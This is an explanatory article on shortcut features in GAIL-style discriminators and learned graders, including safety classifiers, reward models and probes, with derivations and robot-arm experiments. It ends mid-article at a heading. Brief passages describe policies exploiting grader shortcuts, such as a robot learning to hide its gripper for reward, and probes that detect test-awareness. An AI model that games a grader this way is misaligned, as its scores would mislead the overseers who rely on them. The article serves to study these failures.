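# Shortcut features in adversarial discriminators and learned graders of model outputs

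## What do discriminators and learned graders do, and what is a shortcut feature?

Developers of machine-learning systems often use one model to score the outputs of another. They may use the scores to train the second model, which then tends to produce more of whatever scores highly, or to measure something about its outputs, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that count as harmful. The scoring model has usually learned its standard from examples, and those examples usually fit more than one standard. For instance, a model trained to recognise cows only from pictures of cows on grass may learn to recognise grass instead. Researchers call a cue like the grass a shortcut feature, or a spurious feature.

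A discriminator is a model that estimates whether an example comes from a given collection of good examples or from the model in training. A learned grader is any model that scores outputs, including discriminators and the models that safety teams use to judge whether a text is harmful.

### The adversarial training loop

The discriminator comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other: a generator, which turned random noise into images, and a discriminator, which estimated the probability that an image came from the real data rather than the generator. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each improving in response to the other. They also proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution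 exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to learning a task from recorded demonstrations. Their learner gets no reward from the environment and cannot ask the expert for more data. The demonstrations form the expert set. The generator is now a policy, a function that picks an action in each situation, and an "example" is a state-action pair, which is a situation and the action the expert or policy took in it. Training repeats in a loop.

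1. Run the current policy in the environment (a physics simulator, in most of their experiments) and record the state-action pairs.
2. Put these next to pairs from the expert set, label the expert pairs 1 and the policy's pairs 0, and adjust the discriminator so that its outputs fit the labels better. The measure of fit is cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier that outputs probabilities.
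3. Score the policy's pairs with the updated discriminator, turn the scores into rewards, and take one step of reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one step, because the estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, is noisy.

The loop then repeats with new outputs. This alternation, called co-training, keeps the discriminator working on outputs close to what the generator currently produces.

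Written out, the discriminator D maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

where s is the state, a the action, and D(s,a) the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert set. The first term is an average over expert pairs. It is zero when D gives them all probability 1, and it falls steeply as D approaches 0, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. The second term does the same for the generator's pairs, with the direction reversed. Nothing in either term refers to the task. Whether the robot stayed on its feet enters only so far as it helps to tell the two sets apart. The formula has lasted well: *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives the same one.

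The usual reward for the generator is

$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

With natural logarithms, a pair that the discriminator rates at 0.1 earns about 0.11, a pair at 0.5 earns 0.69, and one at 0.99 earns 4.6. The reward thus climbs fastest where the discriminator is nearly certain that it is looking at the expert. (Readers who go back to Ho and Ermon will find the signs the other way round. Their D is the probability that a pair did *not* come from the expert, and their policy minimises the cost log D, which amounts to the same thing.)

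This reward function is always positive, so a policy can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. In half of their ten tasks, the episode could end early, for example if the simulated robot fell over, and longer episodes went with better behaviour. In those tasks, the positive reward did much better than the alternatives, but its advantage disappeared when they added a correction that pushes episodes toward the length of the demonstrations. They attribute much of the learning to the reward's built-in preference for long episodes rather than to imitation. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned anything about the task.

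Still, the method works well enough to explain its popularity. On nine simulated control tasks, policies trained with it nearly always beat the alternatives Ho and Ermon tried. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, these policies matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while plain supervised copying of the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

The expert examples and the generator's outputs can also be text. *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a large model's answers as the expert set and a small model as the generator. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written text as the expert set and trains a language model as the generator. Its reward is a correctness score of 1 or 0 multiplied by the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the output, so a bug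 fix that fails its tests gets zero reward even if it looks human-written.

### Four kinds of learned grader

Safety work relies on graders that differ in what they take in and how they came by their standard.

A **trained classifier** learns from examples that carry labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". *WildGuard* (2024) is an open classifier that flags harmful user prompts and harmful model responses, and detects whether the model refused. Classifiers can be used as filters in front of users, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that one that catches harmful requests can still be too restrictive to use if it also blocks harmless ones. They can also be used to measure how often violations occur. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that, in exchanges about self-harm that began with human-written queries, three safety classifiers found violations at rates of 0.07%, 0.60% and 2.08%. The highest rate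 is about thirty times the lowest, so a reported violation rate depends on the grader as well as the model.

A **reward model** is trained on human comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training pushes the model to give that answer the higher score. Developers then use the score as the reward when they train a chatbot, just as imitation learning uses the discriminator's score. Unlike a discriminator, which is trained only on records of who produced each output, a reward model is trained on people's judgments of the answers.

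A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses simple probes to detect whether a model is facing a test or ordinary use. It averages the activations on examples of each kind, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, and scores new inputs by how far they lie along it. It builds one probe for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in total. It also compares the probes with crude rules based on prompt length or special tokens, to check whether the probes detect anything beyond such surface features. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model computes anyway, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their use as monitors for misuse. Trained classifiers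 usually have less information to work with. The four that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses for comparison read only the raw text.

A **prompted judge** is a general language model that grades according to instructions, without being trained to grade. Damani and colleagues scored short stories by having one language model choose between each generated story and a human-written one, and trained on the win rate. For the final evaluation they used a stronger judge with a different prompt, because a generator can overfit to a particular judge.

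One of these kinds can also supply the training labels for another. In *Safe responses matter* (2026), language models with prompt templates label outputs as harmful or safe, and those labels are used to train small classifiers on another model's activations. The system releases a text if more than half of the selected classifiers vote that it is safe. If an irrelevant feature affects the language models' labels, the classifiers can learn to rely on it too, since there are no human labels at that step to correct the error.

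### Cows, grass and X-rays

The target property is what the designer wants the score to track, such as the presence of a cow for an animal recogniser or harmfulness for a safety grader.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow". Grass is a **shortcut feature** for such a system because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes something a cow.

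Beery and colleagues also ran a more systematic test using wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so photograph the same background repeatedly. A classifier trained on images from ten locations misidentified 19% of animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% in pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the scenery and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Scenery is probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations and still affect the cropped pictures.

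A high score on held-out data from the same dataset cannot rule out a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended answer. The paper therefore defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

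A **constant feature** has the same value in every expert example, but it is not necessarily a shortcut. Suppose that all the cow photographs came from one photographer whose camera prints the date in the corner. The date stamp is a perfect shortcut if the other photographs lack it, but it predicts nothing if the same camera took those too. The presence of a cow is also constant across the cow photographs, and it is the feature the designer wanted the model to use.

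The date stamp is also a case of **provenance leakage**, in which something in an example reveals how or where it was produced, and that gives away the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, knowing the hospital was enough for a decent guess. Unlike the grass in cow photographs, which is there because cows graze, the token was there because of how the hospital took its X-rays and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

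### A label for origin and a label for content

Recognising the hospital was a mistake for the X-ray classifier, but a discriminator is trained to recognise the source of each example. Its label records that source, and its objective rewards any feature that helps to predict it. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where robots learned from camera images, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) separate task-relevant features from spurious ones, but this distinction is the designer's and is not part of the loss function. Damani and colleagues faced a clear case of this problem with their bug fixes. Their generator writes out its reasoning before giving its code, while the human demonstrations contain only code. A discriminator could have separated the two sets perfectly by checking for the reasoning and ignoring the code, so they removed the reasoning first.

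A safety grader's label should describe what the example contains. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whether a chemist or a chatbot wrote them, and whichever dataset they are in. A grader that relies on origin will mislabel harmful text from a source it associates with harmless text, and vice versa. Whether real graders do this depends on how people assembled the labelled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists some classifiers whose developers collected and annotated existing text, and others whose training data a model wrote from a set of rules. If the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources, origin could also predict the content label. This has to be checked for each grader, and no experiment on a discriminator can settle it.

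The two scores also behave differently over time. A discriminator's score depends on the current generator. If the generator improves until its outputs match the expert set, the ideal score for an expert demonstration falls to ½, even though the demonstration is no worse. A harmfulness score should not change because another model improved. The two scores can also differ on a single answer. If a chatbot in training gives a correct and harmless answer in a style that no human expert would use, the discriminator should score it close to 0, while the safety grader should label it "harmless".

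## Why do features shared by all expert examples mislead a discriminator?

A discriminator's score reflects how common an example is in the expert set compared with how often the generator produces it. If every expert example has some feature and the generator's outputs lack it, those outputs score badly however well they do the task. A short derivation shows when this ruins the training signal and when it does only minor harm.

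### The best possible discriminator

Take one example x. Write p_E(x) for its density under the expert set (roughly, how common examples like it are there) and p_G(x) for its density under the generator. If training uses equal numbers from both sources, x contributes

$$p_E(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best output for that example:

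$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_G(x)} = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_G(x)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for a discriminator that can represent any function. An example twice as common in the expert data has r = 2 and scores ⅔. Since 1 − D\* equals 1/(1 + r), the usual reward −log(1 − D) becomes log(1 + r).

Now describe each example by its target property t, such as how well a robot lifts a block, and a possible shortcut c, such as the colour of the robot's gripper. Suppose the two are independent within each source, so that knowing the gripper's colour tells you nothing about the quality of the lift, either among the expert examples or among the generator's. The densities then multiply, and so do their ratios:

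$$r = r_t\, r_c, \qquad \text{reward} = \log(1 + r_t\, r_c)$$

Nothing in the formula marks r_t as the factor that matters. Swapping the two leaves the reward unchanged.

If a fraction q of the generator's outputs share a constant feature, r_c is 1/q for those outputs and 0 for the rest. When q = 1, r_c is 1 for every output and the feature has no effect, as with a date stamp that appears on every photograph in both sets.

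### What a shortcut does to the reward

Suppose good behaviour is equally common in both sources (r_t = 1), while poor behaviour is a tenth as common among the experts as in the other source (r_t = 0.1). The rewards are then as follows.

| Shortcut ratio | Good behaviour | Poor behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_c = 1 | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.598 |
| r_c = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| r_c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

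The middle row could arise if nearly all the generator's outputs show a dark gripper and only 1% of the expert examples do. The difference in reward between good and poor behaviour shrinks by a factor of about 67, but good behaviour still receives about ten times the reward of poor behaviour, up from about seven times.

An algorithm that responds only to relative reward therefore loses nothing in the middle row. Damani and colleagues train their language models with GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and, in its usual form, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. For an answer that passes their correctness check, the reward is D, which nearly equals log(1 + r) when r is small. With one good and one poor answer, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1 in the first two rows. In the third row, the two rewards are equal, so there is no difference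 to rescale.

Changing the reward formula can have a similar effect. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that early in training, when the generated images are obviously fake, log(1 − D) is almost flat and gives the generator little to learn from. They suggested maximising log D instead. With this formula, the rewards for good and poor behaviour differ by 1.7 when r_c = 1 and by 2.3 when r_c = 0.01. In robotics, however, a policy can gain by ending the episode early, because log D is always negative.

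So if the scores are exact and every output has the same positive r_c, rescaling can repair nearly all the damage a shortcut does. But real scores are estimates. An error of 0.01 is small compared with a difference of 0.598, yet larger than the whole difference in the middle row, and rescaling magnifies the error along with the difference.

A discriminator is also likely to make large errors where a shortcut is strong. Cross-entropy training adjusts the network in proportion to the gap between its output and the label. Once a shortcut has brought the outputs close to 1 for the experts and 0 for the generator, the gaps almost vanish, and further training teaches the network little about the task. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how classifiers that separate images from noise can become very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images, after which their weights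 barely change.

Limited data makes this worse. In the experiments in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), estimating r with a classifier typically worked when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was less than about 20 nats, but was often severely inaccurate when the divergence was larger. In one test, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. A feature that every expert example has, and that 1% of the generator's outputs have, adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the divergence. Five such features, if independent, would add more than 20 nats, and camera images from two different set-ups could easily differ in five ways.

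When r_c = 0 for everything the generator produces, even unlimited data and a perfect discriminator don't help. The best discriminator then outputs 1 on all the real data and 0 on all the generated samples. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) treats this case formally and describes it as a problem in practice. A robot that lifts the block gets the same score as one that knocks it off the table. A trained network's outputs would still vary a little, but the variation would depend on how the network extrapolates and need not favour the better robot.

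Everything so far assumed that t and c are independent. If they aren't, a shortcut can reverse the ranking. Suppose the gripper is in view only when the robot reaches for the block. Good behaviour then exposes the wrong colour and has r_c = 0.01, while a robot that never reaches has r_c = 1. The good behaviour scores 0.010 and the poor behaviour 0.095, an order that rescaling preserves, so the policy learns to keep its gripper out of the picture.

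### Features the generator can and cannot change

Some shortcuts disappear because the generator copies them. Suppose every expert answer ends with a one-line summary, and the generator writes such a summary 1% of the time. This feature is controllable because the generator can add a summary to any answer. For answers with a summary, r_c is 100, so a poor answer with one earns a reward of 2.40, while a good answer without one earns 0. Training will therefore favour summaries before it favours quality. The advantage shrinks as summaries become common. When half the answers have one, r_c is 2, and a poor answer with a summary earns 0.18, compared with 1.10 for a good answer with one. When all the answers have one, the rewards return to 0.095 for a poor answer and 0.693 for a good one. In this idealised case, the shortcut slows training and the generator keeps adding summaries, but it still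 learns the task.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) gives the analogy of a camera operator who chooses what to film, guided by a classifier that separates cows from camels. If the scenery is an easier cue for the classifier than the animals are, the operator may end up filming scenery with no animals in it. Similarly, a policy could settle into situations that resemble the expert's only in irrelevant ways.

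A generator also does not always copy a feature, even when it can. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a policy to imitate an expert at Klask, a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg with a magnet beneath the board. The expert, another trained policy, could command speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. The imitating policy could command up to 1.0, and it commanded exactly that limit on 99.65% of steps and played badly. Sohm and colleagues suspect that the discriminator may have separated the two players by the size of their commands alone, though they say their experiment cannot show whether it did.

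Two measurements by Sohm and colleagues cast doubt on a strong version of this explanation. A discriminator that used the speed difference well would have been right almost every time, but the actual discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%. When they took recorded expert moves and varied only the distance between peg and ball, its output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, barely above a guess. They had frozen the discriminator whenever it correctly identified more than 75% of the policy's moves, which may have kept it weak. A weak discriminator rewards the policy little for slowing down, so the speed difference could persist even though the policy was able to remove it.

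The generator cannot control some other features at all. Żołna and colleagues give overall brightness and the initial conditions of an episode as examples. They suggest that shortcuts may be a worse problem in robotics than in image generation, because an image generator produces all of its discriminator's input, while a robot cannot control the lighting or the camera. A language model is closer to the image generator, since it produces every word of its answer.

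If an uncontrollable feature has the same value in all the generator's episodes, it shrinks the rewards as in the table. If it varies between episodes, the reward depends partly on luck. A poor attempt from a starting position that is ten times as common among the experts (r_c = 10) earns 0.693, while a good attempt from a position that is a tenth as common (r_c = 0.1) earns 0.095. These are the rewards in the first row of the table, swapped between the two behaviours. Comparing attempts within a group fixes this only if every attempt in the group starts from the same position.

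### Why shortcuts matter more as the generator improves

At the start of training, success at the task often separates expert examples from the generator's well. Suppose experts succeed in 90% of their demonstrations and the generator in 10% of its attempts. A discriminator that guesses "expert" for every success and "generator" for every failure is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a shortcut feature, which the generator cannot change, appears in 80% of expert examples and 20% of the generator's. Guessing by the shortcut alone is right 80% of the time, so success is the better clue.

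Once the generator succeeds half the time, judging by success is right in only 70% of cases, while the shortcut is right in 80%. When the generator succeeds as often as the experts, judging by success is no better than chance, but the shortcut's accuracy is still 80%. The ratio r_t is then 1 for both successes and failures, so only r_c still separates the sets.

Żołna and colleagues describe the same drift in robot training. As the policy improves, the discriminator relies more on spurious features, the rewards become uninformative, and performance gets worse. Co-training contributes to this because the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's current outputs. Task performance soon stops separating those outputs from the expert examples, and the discriminator can then reduce its loss only by using whatever features still differ.

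For the same reason, high discriminator accuracy late in training could mean either that the generator still does the task badly or that it does the task well but differs from the experts in some other way.

### Where constant features come from

The most obvious source of these shared features is the recording set-up. All the demonstrations may come from one camera, one room and one robot. The robot in training may look different, if only because real robots pick up scratches and wear after the demonstrations are recorded, as Żołna and colleagues point out. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) defines the problem by dividing each camera image into information about completing the goal, which is the same in both settings, and visual distractors, which contribute nothing to it.

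The way data is stored or reconstructed can also leave a trace. Sohm and colleagues released 27 minutes of human play on the physical Klask robot. They worked out the players' actions afterwards from the change in position between consecutive observations, so in every human example those observations predict the recorded action almost perfectly. A policy's own commands would match its movements less closely because the motors have friction and delays. A discriminator given both actions and observations could therefore distinguish the policy from the humans by how well the two agree, without assessing the quality of the play. Sohm and colleagues warn that this is a leakage risk for any imitation method that uses the velocity readings.

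Expert examples that differ from one another can still share a feature if the set is small. If there are 100 demonstrations, each with its own arrangement of blocks, then "the arrangement is one of these 100" is true of every expert example and of almost nothing the generator produces. The discriminators of Żołna and colleagues memorised block positions in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would lead to overfitting. Adding demonstrations with new arrangements weakens this shortcut, because the discriminator eventually cannot memorise them all, but it does not remove features that the demonstrations share because they were recorded with the same camera.

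The people who provide the examples have habits too, which may include opening every answer with a compliment or always approaching a block from the left. Ovinnikov and Buhmann imitated such habits in a simple navigation task by giving their simulated experts different intermediate goals on the way to the real one. A discriminator could learn to reward these detours as well as reaching the real goal. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) later argued in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* that pooling demonstrations from different people under a single "expert" label associates that label with the places these people prefer to visit. Both papers deal with habits that differ between experts. A habit that all the experts share is harder to notice because every demonstration contains it.

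### Why constancy does not identify a shortcut

If the experts are good, they always reach the goal, so a designer who removed every feature that never varies across the expert set would also remove task success. Suppose every demonstration ends with the block in the box and shows a light gripper, and 1% of the generator's outputs have each of these features. Then the ratio r is 100 for both, and someone who saw only the numbers, without labels, couldn't tell which feature was which. More data of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of two equal ratios.

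This is a special case of a known problem. Ovinnikov and colleagues note that recovering a reward from expert behaviour is generally ill-posed, because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show how it arises in ordinary classification with a small example. Each item has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. The first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%, with independent mismatches. The data mix two environments, or sets of conditions, in equal parts. In one account, the first feature is the real basis of the label and matches it 75% of the time in both environments. The second is a shortcut that matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other account, the second feature is the real basis and matches 85% of the time in both environments, while the first is a shortcut that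 matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both accounts produce exactly the same mixed data. Lin and colleagues prove that such rival accounts exist very generally, so no method can learn which feature is the shortcut without extra information or assumptions.

They also tested this on two datasets of coloured digits, one where the label really depended on the digit's shape and one where it really depended on its colour. In the test pictures, the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary training got 14.5% of them right in the shape dataset and 80.1% in the colour dataset. A method that attempted to infer the environments got 67.2% right for shape and 17.8% for colour. Each method had a built-in bias that happened to suit one of the two datasets. A method that was given the environment of each training picture did reasonably well on both, with 66.4% for shape and 84.7%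 for colour.

Knowing the environments doesn't help if the shortcut behaves the same way in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a model in which each shortcut feature equals the label multiplied by a coefficient, plus normally distributed noise. If the coefficients are identical in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the real features. In their simulations, a method had to pick out 4 real features from 20. When the shortcut's behaviour hardly varied between environments, the method found 20% of the real features, the same as random picking would. With more variation, it found them all. But variation may not be enough, because under an assumption about computational hardness, Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data identify the real feature but no fast algorithm can find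 it.

These results concern classifiers whose labels describe content. The problem is harder for a discriminator, because its label is the example's origin. If one camera filmed all the demonstrations and another filmed the robot in training, the camera always predicts the label. The designer can break that link by recording demonstrations with several cameras, including the one used in training. But choosing to vary the camera, and not whether the block ends up in the box, assumes that the camera is irrelevant. Żołna and colleagues accept that some such assumption is unavoidable. They assume that the expert and the robot differ only in irrelevant ways in certain frames, which they usually take from the start of existing episodes.

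If every reference text is a biomedical abstract, the discriminator will reward the generator for writing biomedical abstracts. Calling this a shortcut depends on whether the designer wanted abstracts or just clear writing about medicine.

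## What have robot imitation experiments shown, and which remedies worked there?

The clearest evidence that discriminators take shortcuts comes from simulated robot arms. In 2019, Żołna and colleagues trained two kinds of arm to lift, stack and insert objects. For each task, people steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. A test episode lasts 200 steps and earns one point for each step on which the task is complete. The policies trained with a discriminator never received these points. Their only reward came from the discriminator, a network that was given single moments, without the actions, and estimated whether each came from a demonstration.

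The standard method in these experiments is GAIL, the adversarial imitation loop that Ho and Ermon introduced. The new method, TRAIL (Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning), changes the discriminator's objective. Żołna and colleagues also tried behaviour cloning, which copies the experts' actions without a discriminator.

### Memorised blocks and a recoloured gripper

In the simplest task, GAIL learned to lift a red block with the arm satisfactorily. Żołna and colleagues then added a blue block and a green block that played no part in the task. The arm looked the same in the demonstrations and in training. Behaviour cloning did about as well as before, but every version of GAIL got worse. The discriminators had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations, which was enough for perfect accuracy.

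To check this explanation, they started the robot's training episodes from arrangements taken from the demonstrations, so that the arrangement no longer revealed the source. GAIL then did much better, even though the test episodes still used new arrangements. They also recorded 25 extra demonstrations that they kept out of training. The GAIL discriminator's scores approached 1 for the 100 training demonstrations but were below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it misclassified the new human demonstrations as the robot's.

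Held-out demonstrations can expose memorised details in this way, but not a feature that every demonstration shares, such as the colour of the gripper. In another version of the lifting task, the demonstrations and the agent's own attempts showed grippers of different colours, one light and one dark. GAIL's performance fell, even though its training images included random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. TRAIL still did better than the human demonstrators.

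To test how a perfect shortcut would affect training, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave a reward of 1 to every frame from a demonstration and 0 to every frame from the robot. According to the density-ratio argument, a robot should learn nothing from its own attempts under this rule, because they all receive the same reward. With the extra blocks on the table, the policy failed as expected, with average rewards below 5. In plain lifting, however, it reached about half of TRAIL's reward.

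This is probably because the learning algorithm also trains on stored demonstrations. Each step in those demonstrations has a reward of 1, so the policy can learn that situations like the expert's are valuable and move towards them. When extra blocks are in new positions, the policy's camera images would rarely resemble a demonstration closely enough for this to help. A policy can therefore have some success on an easy task even when its reward contains no information about how well it is doing.

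### How TRAIL unlearns a shortcut

TRAIL adds constraining sets of expert and robot frames that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The discriminator should be unable to tell the expert from the robot on these frames.

Żołna and colleagues used two methods to collect frames that show no skill. Usually they took the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the robot has done much yet. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the robot's, it must be using something other than skill, such as the gripper's colour or the position of the blocks. The other method was to record the arm moving at random in both settings.

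Each update of the discriminator then works as follows.

1. Take ordinary expert and robot frames and compute the usual objective, G. This is the sum of log D over the expert frames and log(1 − D) over the robot frames.
2. Take equal numbers of expert and robot frames from the constraining sets and measure the discriminator's accuracy on them. An expert frame counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5, and a robot frame if it scores less than 0.5.
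3. If this accuracy is one half or more, subtract the constraining frames' G from the ordinary frames' G. If it is lower, leave the ordinary objective unchanged.
4. Adjust the discriminator to increase the result.

As a formula, the discriminator maximises

$$G(\text{ordinary}) - \mathbf{1}[\text{accuracy} \ge \tfrac12]\; G(\text{constraining})$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

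Suppose the discriminator correctly scores an expert frame from the constraining sets at 0.9 and a robot frame at 0.2. Their G is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, so subtracting it adds 0.33 to the objective. If both frames scored 0.5, subtracting G would add 1.39. The discriminator therefore does better on this objective when it cannot separate the two frames.

The accuracy condition prevents the discriminator from learning the shortcut backwards. G has no lower limit, so without the condition the discriminator could keep improving its objective by labeling expert frames "robot" with ever greater confidence. With the condition, the reversed objective switches off as soon as accuracy falls below one half.

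On the hardest version of the lifting task, which combined the recoloured gripper with the extra blocks, early frames and random movements worked about equally well. Both versions of TRAIL overtook behaviour cloning, though they took longer than on the easier versions of the task, and GAIL never made much progress. Early frames are more practical because they require no extra data collection. On two other tasks, using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, but performance gradually declined beyond 20, presumably because later frames contain some purposeful movement, which the discriminator then learns to ignore.

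Żołna and colleagues write that TRAIL needs no knowledge of the possible shortcuts. The designer must still know which frames contain no evidence of skill. The first 10 frames would not contain a shortcut that appears only later, such as a demonstrator's habit of approaching the block from the left. Żołna and colleagues accept that sets covering only some irrelevant features will bring only some of the benefit, and that suitable sets may be impossible to build for some tasks.

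### Stopping episodes before success

Constraining sets weaken the shortcut. Żołna and colleagues also used a second technique, actor early stopping, because task success distinguishes the expert from the robot less well as the robot improves. They cut the robot's training episodes short, which keeps completed tasks rare in the robot's data while they remain common in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can still use success to identify the expert.

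The stopping rule ends an episode when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median so far for 10 steps in a row. GAIL with this rule reached human performance on three tasks using one of the arms. Stopping based on the true task reward worked even better, but a designer who had that reward would have little need for a discriminator. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the best number differed between tasks.

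Early stopping was not enough for harder tasks. On four tasks in which nobody had planted a shortcut (lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block), TRAIL reached expert level every time. GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion. Behaviour cloning partly solved lifting but none of the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning, given the true reward and the stored demonstrations, solved only lifting. The true reward is zero until the task is done, whereas a good discriminator can reward progress.

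TRAIL also depended on image augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images with changes such as cropping, rotation, noise and colour shifts. The table gives the approximate best reward within the first 12 hours of training. Both methods used early stopping, so they differ only in the constraining sets.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
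| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither remedy was enough alone. Augmentation reached 30 and constraining sets reached 10. This may be because the first 10 frames of 100 demonstrations give only 1,000 frames to apply the constraint to. A network that sees the same images repeatedly can memorise them as exceptions and keep using block positions everywhere else. Augmentation makes this harder by randomly altering the images. In plain lifting, TRAIL did well without augmentation, so the combination matters most where there is a lot to memorise.

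### Limiting how much the discriminator can learn

A simpler remedy would be to weaken the discriminator without specifying which features it should ignore. Żołna and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to fail. First, the discriminator needs the red block's position to reward lifting, and a restriction that hides the positions of the blue and green blocks would probably hide the red one's too. Second, if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, a strong restriction may prevent the discriminator from learning the task but still let it learn the shortcut.

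Their experiments with such restrictions gave mixed results. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. They got better results from a more drastic restriction, in which they passed the images through a network with fixed random weights and trained only a tiny discriminator on the output. Combined with early stopping, this beat behaviour cloning on the task with extra blocks. TRAIL was clearly better, but this result is evidence that a general restriction can help.

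Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, proposed limiting how much information the discriminator receives about each input. An encoder turns the input into a noisy code, and the discriminator sees only the code. A penalty on the code's information content enforces the limit, and its weight rises during training when the code exceeds the limit and falls when the code stays below it. Separating two equally common sources without error takes one bit of information, or about 0.69 in natural-logarithm units. Peng and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 in the same units, so the discriminator cannot always be right, and its scores are less likely to reach the extremes where the reward no longer differs between good and bad behaviour.

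The tests used a simulated humanoid that had to imitate a single motion-capture recording of each skill. The bottleneck reduced GAIL's average joint-angle error from 0.84 to 0.40 radians on a cartwheel, from 1.07 to 0.34 on a spinning kick, and from 0.17 to 0.13 on running. Adding a gradient penalty, which also discourages abrupt changes in the discriminator's output, helped on most skills. Adding noise to the discriminator's input usually helped less than the bottleneck.

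Peng and colleagues' test with video is closer to the problem of shortcuts in images. The humanoid had to learn to run from a clip, with rewards calculated from 64-by-64-pixel images. The policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run, but GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences both failed. They also mapped which pixels most affected each discriminator's output. With the bottleneck, these pixels lay in coherent patches around the runner, while GAIL's map had less structure. The clip showed a synthetic scene, and they did not test whether the discriminator would resist a planted shortcut.

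The bottleneck may well fail against a strong shortcut, because it limits how much information the discriminator can use but doesn't control what that information is about. If the gripper's colour always reveals the source, the most efficient way to use the limited information is to keep a noisy version of the colour. Adding details about the lift would use more information without making the classification more accurate. The discriminator's scores would then be less extreme, but they still wouldn't reflect the lift. This supports the objection that strong restrictions can make the problem worse, but it is only an argument, because Żołna and colleagues cite the bottleneck without testing it on their robot arms.

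### Hiding the setting with gradient reversal

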